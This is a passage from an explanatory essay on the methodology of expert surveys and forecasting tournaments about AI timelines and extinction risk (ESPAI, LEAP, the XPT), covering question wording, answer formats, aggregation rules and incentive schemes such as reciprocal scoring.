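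Dietterich is right that an estimate that assumes HLMI is not a forecast, and anyone who quotes it should state the assumption. But the assumption can't have produced the 5% figure, because the three extinction questions don't include it and their medians were just as high or higher. A deeper version of his objection is that asking for the probability of extinction may itself suggest that extinction is a serious possibility, and someone who had never considered it may write 5% because 0% seems closed-minded. All four questions would share this bias, so comparing them can't reveal it.

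The random half who started with everyday harms could provide a partial test of whether considering misinformation first lowers people's estimates of extremely bad outcomes, but Grace doesn't say whether the two halves differed. The test would be only partial because the list of eleven scenarios included the catastrophe from badly set goals. Grace and colleagues do report a relevant comparison for a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. They gave everyone four examples of such research, including work on long-term existential risks, and gave half the respondents a fifth example about reducing bias in AI models. Making the description a little less focused on existential risk had no detectable effect on the answers.

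His complaint about missing analysis applies to almost any survey that takes 16 minutes. It is a good reason not to treat the answers as a risk assessment, but they can still show what researchers think.

### Predicting what a panel will say

Respondents can also misread a question, and so can the people reporting the results. In its 2025 survey, LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030, which it called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. This is a metaprediction, a forecast of other people's judgments, rather than an estimate of how likely each scenario is.

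The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid-progress scenario. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) originally described this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. A footnote came closer, but it still described the answer as the probability that panelists would choose the scenario. A predicted share differs from a probability, since someone who expects a party to get 45% of the vote may be almost certain that it will win, or that it will lose.

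To see how far apart the numbers can be, let q be the probability that a panelist gives to rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel that this person expects to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share expected to choose it otherwise. The share they should expect overall is

expected share = q × a + (1 − q) × b

In an example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 36%, which is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule because the rule penalises the square of the error. If LEAP penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, because the panelist thinks that share is the most likely.

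The calculation also works in reverse, from a panelist's answer to their belief. With the same a and b, a panelist who answers 23% thinks rapid progress is only 4% likely. If they expect everyone to recognise the right scenario, the same answer means they think it is 23% likely. If they expect only 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and nobody to choose it by mistake, it means they think it is 38% likely. We therefore can't tell from the published average how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

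Soon after the report came out in November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that its percentages weren't probabilities. Bouchard also noticed that FRI had left out the words "best matching", which matter because someone who expects even less progress than the slow scenario still has to choose it. FRI quickly agreed to restore the words, but Bouchard could not persuade it about the percentages. The pseudonymous writer titotal then took up the argument with Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger of FRI, and FRI corrected the report in three places. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

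Correcting the description couldn't fix answers from panelists who had misread the question. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what panelists had to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. Others probably did too, so the 23% may be an average of some panelists' predicted shares and other panelists' probabilities.

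FRI had good reasons for using a metaprediction. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but FRI can score forecasts of the panel's votes by counting them. Karger also argued that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what the others will say. But, as titotal replied, a single number mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. He proposed asking directly for each scenario's probability and adding a question about the panel that FRI could score. This would lengthen the survey but show what the experts believe about AI, which is what most readers want to know.

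Karger also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and this seems right. For example, the contrast between the panel and the heads of AI companies appears in other questions too. If panelists expected a few colleagues to choose "rapid" by mistake, their own probability was probably below 23%, which would make the contrast sharper.

LEAP still uses the panel's future opinion to define when AGI has arrived. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute [FRI], 2026) describes a survey that asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it does. Because the question asked for a probability, readers can't mistake a share of the panel for one. But the median year of 2050 is a forecast of when most panelists will agree, which could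 be well after the first system meets the definition. FRI has planned LEAP to run for three years, so respondents must also imagine the opinions of a panel that may no longer exist.

The definition also differs from HLMI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Unlike HLMI, it needn't do physical work and can cost more than the people it replaces. A footnote to the same article defines AGI more loosely in some ways and more strictly in others, as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could pass the 90th percentile years before it matched the best person in every field. LEAP's 2050 is therefore a date for majority agreement that AI can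 do non-physical work, while ESPAI's 2047 is a date for when AI could feasibly do all work.

### When the speaker supplies the definition

Readers can find these problems in ESPAI and LEAP because the organisers published the exact wording. In most interviews, including those behind *The Scaling Era*, each speaker supplies the definition. When two guests give different dates, there is no random assignment of wordings to show how much of the difference comes from their definitions and how much from real disagreement about AI. The gap between HLMI and FAOL suggests that wording alone could account for decades.

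An interviewer has the advantage of being able to ask what the guest means. Van Erven's objections to the extinction questions would make good follow-up questions about how it would happen, what the AI could do, and when. Survey organisers can use the same technique before they send out a survey. AI Impacts had test respondents take its survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were working out an answer. If LEAP's organisers had listened to a few panelists work through its scenarios this way, they might have found that some were giving a probability.

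## How answers are given and combined

Two people who understand a question the same way and hold the same belief can still give a survey different numbers because one has to name a year and the other a probability. How the organisers choose to combine the answers can also change the result.

### A year or a probability

ESPAI's fixed-probabilities questions ask how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Its fixed-years questions ask for the chance that the milestone will happen within periods such as 10, 20 and 40 years. A random half of the respondents got each format.

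In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that people asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away (2040), while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away (2057). The published date of 2047 depends on the organisers' decision to use both formats equally. If they had used only one, the date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later.

The effect also appears for jobs that are much easier to imagine a machine doing. Adamczewski reports that when respondents were asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

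*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presented the first ESPAI survey, found the effect in all its prediction questions and in pilot studies. It also noted that recent surveys on HLMI had fixed the probabilities and asked for years, while psychologists who study forecasting usually fix the years and ask for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, for example, might well have given later dates in the second format. Comparisons between rounds of ESPAI are safer because every round used both formats. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

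It is unclear why the two formats produce different answers. Asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes that it will, which may make the milestone seem more certain. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years may encourage people to spread their probabilities across whatever years are listed and keep some back for later. Giving another group a list of 20, 40 and 80 years would test this second explanation. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers about HLMI, so averaging their results is a compromise and cannot be assumed to correct the error.

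### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

The form of the answer can affect risk estimates far more. Alongside the XPT, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, writing with FRI. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

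FRI then asked the same group again in a different way. It first showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then filled in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance". In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

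The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result can't show which mattered more. In the comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader suggested testing them separately by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group odds for common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. A different reader expected the format to matter even with few examples, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections.

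A follow-up gives some evidence of anchoring, the tendency to answer close to a number one has just seen. When FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have treated the list as a scale and picked the lowest point to mean "very unlikely". But people can use percentages just as loosely. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%.

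Anchors don't always have much influence. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* describes a study in which people predicted the results of three experiments in development economics after seeing either small or large reference values. The reference values generally made little difference to the forecasts. Those forecasters probably had some idea of which results were plausible, though, and few people have any such idea about the end of humanity.

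Rounding is another possible explanation. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can't give an answer between 0% and 1%, and 0% seems to rule the event out. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey that also gave some people fixed dates and others fixed probabilities, told respondents that 0% means certainty that something will never happen. A careful person who considered an event nearly impossible might therefore write 1%, but rounding alone can't explain an answer of 5% from someone who believes the chance is one in millions.

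The format may also have confused people in the other direction. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes think a larger X in "1 in X" means a larger risk, so a few of the graduates may have raised X when they meant to give a higher probability. It suggests presenting a figure in several formats at once. A survey could also do this by showing respondents that 5% is 1 in 20 and that 1 in 15 million is about 0.000007%, then asking which they meant.

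### Which answer to believe

The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. If humanity faced a 1-in-15-million risk of extinction in every period as long as the one from 2022 to 2100, it would survive for over a billion years on average, which is longer than animals have existed. The risk from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, is unlikely to be that low.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general reason for distrusting tiny probabilities. An expert's calculation shows how likely an outcome is if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The full probability is

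P(outcome) = P(sound) × P(outcome, if sound) + P(flawed) × P(outcome, if flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk from AI at 1 in 30 million, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. That possibility is a good objection to an estimate of 1 in 30 million, but it doesn't support an estimate of 2% or 5%.

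Giving people examples of rare events can also improve their forecasts. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely someone in the US was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. Karger also mentioned a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking had so far produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, though it had only a few hundred participants at that point. Such experiments can use lightning deaths because records of them exist, but there are no comparable records for extinction by AI.

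In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the 5% median in ESPAI is as fragile as the one in the public survey, which would make it weak evidence of how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if 10% and 50% were confused ways of expressing minuscule risks too. Grace would also expect people who had thought a lot about the subject to have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but their answers were similar to other people's or somewhat higher.

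The argument about whole numbers works against rounding, but the college graduates' median had also been 5%, and it still fell sharply. The argument about people who had thought more is weak, because worried people have more reason to think about the subject. Grace's point about the higher answers is the most persuasive. One ESPAI extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If everyone who answered below 10% really meant zero, the median would fall to zero, but the mean would stay above 10% because the small answers contribute so little to it. The "1 in X" result therefore casts much more doubt on the claim that a typical researcher sees a 5% risk than on the claim that many researchers see a large one. FRI's medians don't show whether the graduates who had given high estimates kept them, and a large minority could have done so without affecting the new median.

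Nobody appears to have repeated the test on experts. Karger said in September 2024 that FRI had not tried it on experts or superforecasters, and more than a year later Grace knew of only one time anyone had observed the effect. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's participants to be less susceptible, since most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker than the one in the public survey would still lower an expert's estimate several hundredfold.

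Surveys asking the public for percentages have not produced stable answers either. In *Public opinion about existential risk*, 395 people in the United States gave a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, in line with FRI's graduates. But *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports a median of 15% among US adults for extinction caused by AI alone by 2100, more than seven times the graduates' 2%.

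### From three points to a curve

Half of ESPAI's respondents supplied years and half supplied probabilities, so Grace and colleagues could combine their answers only after fitting a gamma curve to each person's three points. A gamma curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%, with one adjustable number for its shape and another for its scale. Two adjustable numbers are enough to make a curve pass through two points, but usually not three. The team therefore chose the curve with the smallest total error,

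error = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities in a person's answers and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the curve's probabilities for the same years.

Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts found that when this rule can't match all three points, it tends to match two and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. Under squared error, this is a miss of about ten percentage points, no worse than fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. Adamczewski judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the data.

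He tried a measure of error that penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, other standard families of curves, and flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three points exactly. The gamma distribution is hard to justify, but these alternatives made little difference to the combined forecast or its headline dates, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Replacing the mean with the median matters much more. Adamczewski took the middle probability for a given year instead of averaging everyone's. His preferred forecast also gives equal weight to the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL).

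| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, where the published paper has 2116. The bottom row differs from the others in several ways, but the median's effect can be roughly isolated. Averaging the top two rows with equal weight gives a chance of about 35% in 2048, when the median gives 20%. In 2110 the same average gives 65%, but the median had already passed 80% in 2103. The median therefore makes automation look less likely in the near future and more likely in the long run than the mean does. A minority with high probabilities pulls the mean up in early years, and a minority who still think automation unlikely holds it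 down later, which is why it takes until 2843 to reach 80% for occupations.

Adamczewski expresses very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a few people moving from one cluster to the other could shift the median a long way but would hardly change the mean. The mean is also easy to interpret, since it is the probability someone should hold if they think each respondent is equally likely to be right.

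### Averaging dates and averaging risks

The rule also matters when each person gives a single number. Suppose five people give 2030, 2035, 2050, 2100 and 2300 as their dates for a 50% chance of AGI. The median is 2050 and the mean is 2103, later than four of the five answers. If the last person had said 3000 instead of 2300, the mean would be 2243 and the median would still be 2050.

Real answers can be more extreme than that. Among ESPAI respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median wait was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For a 90% chance of full automation of labor, the median was 100 years and the mean was about a million. A few people presumably entered enormous numbers to mean "practically never". These answers make the mean number of years useless, so the survey team averaged probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

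With probabilities, the difficulty lies at the bottom of the scale. The medians of Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups, 0.1% and 25%, have a mean of 12.6%, which is almost exactly half of the higher figure. The lower one could be 0.1% or 0.0001% and the mean would hardly change. Some researchers therefore recommend the geometric mean of odds, which takes small probabilities more seriously. Each probability p becomes odds, o = p / (1 − p). The n sets of odds are multiplied together and the nth root taken, and the result becomes a probability again:

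O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

P = O / (1 + O)

For probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, the odds are 0.001 and 0.333. Their product is 0.00033, and its square root is 0.0183, which corresponds to a combined probability of 1.8%. The arithmetic mean of the same two probabilities is 12.6%.

Whether the arithmetic or geometric mean is better depends on why the groups disagree. A policymaker who thinks each group has an even chance of being right should use the arithmetic mean and expect a 12.6% risk, of which 12.5 percentage points come from the 50% chance that the risk is 25%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are estimating the same quantity and tend to err by multiples, for example if one guesses ten times too high and the other ten times too low. Adamczewski warns against using it unless one is willing to take extreme predictions at face value.

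That is hard to do when the size of an extreme prediction may depend on the answer format. If the sceptical group had given 1 in 30 million, like the college graduates who saw the list of rare events, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.8% to 0.01%, and the arithmetic mean only from 12.6% to 12.5%. A single answer of exactly zero brings the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other answers are. So many ESPAI respondents had curves at or extremely close to 0% or 100% that Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean without adjustment. He could cap the extreme answers first, but the result then depended heavily on the cap. The arithmetic mean roughly matched a geometric mean in which every probability below 10% counted as 10% and every one above 90% counted as 90%.

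In the XPT, participants forecast the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. When these forecasts are converted to yearly risks and answers of zero are excluded, their mean is 0.12%, their median is 0.013% and their geometric mean is 0.0055%. The method of combining forecasts can therefore change the result by a factor of 22, which is larger than the factor of eight between the median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the same tournament.

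### The spread behind a single figure

A median of 5% could come from a group in which everyone says between 3% and 7%, or from one in which almost half say 0.01% and almost half say 50%. The first group agrees that the risk is modest, but hardly anyone in the second group thinks so, and its members would probably want very different policies from one another.

Expert groups are closer to the second case. Among all XPT participants who gave a figure above zero for extinction from AI by 2100, the lowest 5% put it at about one in a million or less and the highest 5% at about 37% or more. The 29 AI experts had a median of 3%. Two of them gave much lower answers than the rest, whose estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Disagreement among the experts and among the superforecasters is far larger than the gap between the two groups' medians, so a headline comparing the groups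 gives a misleading impression of two camps.

Published confidence intervals can add to this impression. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement remarked on how narrow the 95% intervals for extinction risk were, and another explained that they showed the uncertainty about the group's median. Such an interval shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 ESPAI's interval is narrower than the 2022 interval because the sample was larger. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart, so he shows only the middle half. For the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, that half ranges from 1% to 60%.

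Some of this range comes from the questions, since he pooled people asked about tasks with people asked about occupations, in both formats. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. But the range is still wide among people who answered the same question. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, respondents gave a median answer of 50%. About 15% of them said 10% or less, and about 15% said 95% or more.

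## Tournaments and repeated expert panels

Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. ESPAI's respondents took about 16 minutes, saw none of their colleagues' reasoning, and will never have their answers scored. Forecasting tournaments are designed to get more considered answers. The organisers define in advance exactly what would count as each event happening, pay for accuracy, ask for written reasons, show participants one another's arguments, and let them revise their forecasts. A repeated panel such as LEAP has no debate, but it keeps surveying the same people, so it can track how their opinions change.

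### Inside the XPT

The XPT's organisers found that existing writing about risks from AI used definitions ranging from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. The organisers therefore gave participants about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. A catastrophe meant that at least 10% of the world's population died within five years.

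Everyone forecast the main risks, including AI, nuclear war and biological threats, for dates up to 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost, and could answer more of them.

Participants in the tournament first made private forecasts, then worked in separate teams, then in mixed teams, and finally reviewed what other teams had forecast. The organisers could measure how far months of discussion had moved people by comparing the private forecasts with the final ones. They also collected more than five million words of explanation.

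The organisers asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, once they could check the shorter-range forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

The team recruited experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asking its own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The team accepted more specialists in AI than in climate change because more of the questions concerned AI. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some published accounts swap these two figures, which can't be right because 88 superforecasters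 answered the question on extinction from AI.

Karger called the experts a convenience sample, so it is hard to say whom they represent. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. The experts were therefore probably more worried than a random sample of specialists would have been. Karger also mentioned that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would bias the sample in the other direction. Three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the risks weren't real, so those who took part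 may also have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the method that the XPT later adapted for its long-range questions. They divide forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast f is to m, the median forecast of the other team. The penalty is the squared distance:

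penalty = (f − m)²

Suppose the five members of the other team put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. Their median is 0.5%. Someone who answers 1% is off by 0.5 percentage points and gets a penalty of 0.25, while someone who answers 3% is off by 2.5 points and gets a penalty of 6.25. The first person gets the larger prize, and the organisers can pay it the same week because the calculation doesn't depend on what AI does.

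The method relies on each forecaster expecting the other team to be competent and hard-working. A forecaster's best guess at the other team's answer is then their own best guess at the truth. The method fails if everyone expects the others to be lazy. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have agreed on one of these answers, none of them gains by changing it alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they have to do it too to match her.

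The same study tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win the same money in a lottery, regardless of how well they forecast. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which also accounted for the range people gave around each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

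So predicting superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as predicting actual outcomes, but the superforecasters in this experiment were very accurate, with a median error of −0.87, the best of any group. Nobody knows whether they are accurate about 2100. If they share a mistaken view of AI, reciprocal scoring rewards whoever best predicts that mistaken view.

The rule can also lead people to misreport their beliefs. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares both about being right and about winning the prize. If the two motives have weights a and b, the forecaster's estimate of the truth is T, and the answer they expect from the others is M, their best forecast is

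f = (a × T + b × M) / (a + b)

Someone who believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right should answer 4%. The problem disappears if forecasters expect the others' answers to match their own beliefs, and the study argues that they will when everyone knows the others have good records. That assumption is reasonable for weather forecasts, but an AI expert in the XPT could easily have expected superforecasters to underestimate AI.

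Private knowledge creates a similar difficulty. A forecaster who has found an obscure but important article has reason to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team is unlikely to miss it. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This answer works for documents, but less well for a hunch formed over years of training models that someone can't easily put into words. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance, and suggest keeping the teams anonymous.

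The XPT's organisers avoided some of these problems by asking participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what others would say. A worried expert could give 10% as a personal forecast and predict 1% for the superforecasters without losing any money. But only the predictions about others earned a reward, and Karger said in the interview that the tournament's report mainly uses participants' own forecasts. Its best-known figures for 2100 were therefore not directly incentivised. They differ from survey answers because participants spent much longer on them, had to explain them and heard objections.

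The participants who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of every risk. This is a weak reason to favour low estimates, although *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* presents skill at predicting other forecasters as a substitute for accuracy where accuracy is impossible to measure. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. That isn't surprising, since superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

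### What the two groups predicted

The median expert thought human extinction by 2100 was six times as likely as the median superforecaster did. In this table's rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the row's subject.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
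| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same |

The two groups agreed in the last row, which counts against the idea that the experts exaggerate every risk. Forecasters can base asteroid estimates on records of past impacts, and the groups disagreed most where no such records exist. Percentages can be unreliable for such questions. In FRI's survey of the public, the answers fell sharply when it asked for "1 in X" instead of a percentage, and the estimates in both columns may have the same weakness.

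The groups were much closer on what AI will be able to do. Experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The gap was wider on AI's effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Many superforecasters evidently expected regulation and gradual adoption to slow the effects of very capable machines on society.

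A questionnaire after the tournament allows a rough check on how much of the disagreement about extinction came from timelines. Respondents' median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 2% for AI experts and 0.225% for superforecasters. When asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, they gave 6% and 1% for human extinction. The ratio between the two groups fell only from about nine to six, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the second question covered extinction from any cause.

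People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about engineered diseases and nuclear war. Karger suggested that more and less worried people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. That difference could come from considered opinions about how well governments respond to danger or from temperament, with some people being gloomier than others, and the tournament can't distinguish between the two. Someone's estimate of AI risk may therefore depend a good deal on beliefs that aren't about AI.

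### Why months of debate changed so little

At the start, AI experts privately forecast a 6% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters forecast 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Because both groups lowered their forecasts, the superforecasters ended slightly further from the experts' original figure. The superforecasters may have been more persuasive, or something outside the tournament may have reassured both groups. Karger mentioned the growing attention to AI safety at the time as one possibility, and put little weight on the statistical significance of the change. Karger and colleagues concluded in their 2025 journal article that, across the tournament as a whole, neither group had materially changed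 the other's views.

Some of the arguments were poor. Karger described exchanges in which an expert cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Such exchanges made no progress. In others, someone pointed out a fact the other person had forgotten, and the forecast changed.

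The format didn't help participants resolve their disagreements. They exchanged written comments on an online platform, with no required calls and nobody to steer them towards the source of a disagreement. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. This person had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, whose notes looked hasty. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to examine assumptions. A third wondered whether putting people into teams of experts and superforecasters had made both sides more stubborn.

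Participants also complained about the quality of the people they were arguing with. One superforecaster reported meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another thought only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and someone else saw forecasts that made an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These recollections come from a handful of people who chose to post about the tournament, and one expert remembered it more happily, having persuaded quite a few teammates to raise their estimates. But the participation figures support the complaints. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Thirty-three superforecasters and two AI experts answered an optional question about the largest amount of computing used in an AI experiment. Superforecasters may therefore have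 had few people who could give them the best case for worrying about AI.

Better discussions might still have failed, because the two sides disagreed little about events that could soon be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that they gave similar answers to the shorter-range questions. If both sides expect much the same events by 2030, those events can't show which side is right. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored the questions that had resolved and found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

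Karger suggested, more hopefully, that people who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on what to do about it. The tournament offers some support for this. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share.

### LEAP's panel

The XPT's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. A single tournament can't show how its participants reacted to that release or to later events. For LEAP, which began in June 2025, FRI surveys the same panel roughly every month. Murphy and colleagues say the purpose of LEAP is to map the full range of views about AI among experts and the public, and to find out why people hold them.

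At its launch the panel had 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI sought out prominent people. For example, 30 of the 41 professors among the computer scientists worked at top-20 institutions. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, many of whom had taken part in earlier research. FRI weights the public's answers to match the US population.

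No clear rule determines who counts as prominent, so LEAP's panel can't be taken to represent a profession in the way that ESPAI's sample can. Policy specialists make up more than a third of the experts because FRI recruited that many. FRI's comparisons of the four professional groups showed that they mostly agree, so the mix matters much less than it would if they didn't.

Each wave has a theme, such as robotics or the economy. Panelists give probabilities or dates and explain them in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sometimes asks an open question first, such as what current AI systems can't do, and turns the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next wave. Mistakes in near-term forecasts can also show up quickly. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to reach 33% on a set of hard programming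 problems by the end of 2030, and FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

### AGI and the impact of AI

In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it is that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, meaning affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance. The institute then asked panelists to assume that this will happen and say when. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

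It is easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough idea of the full forecast:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

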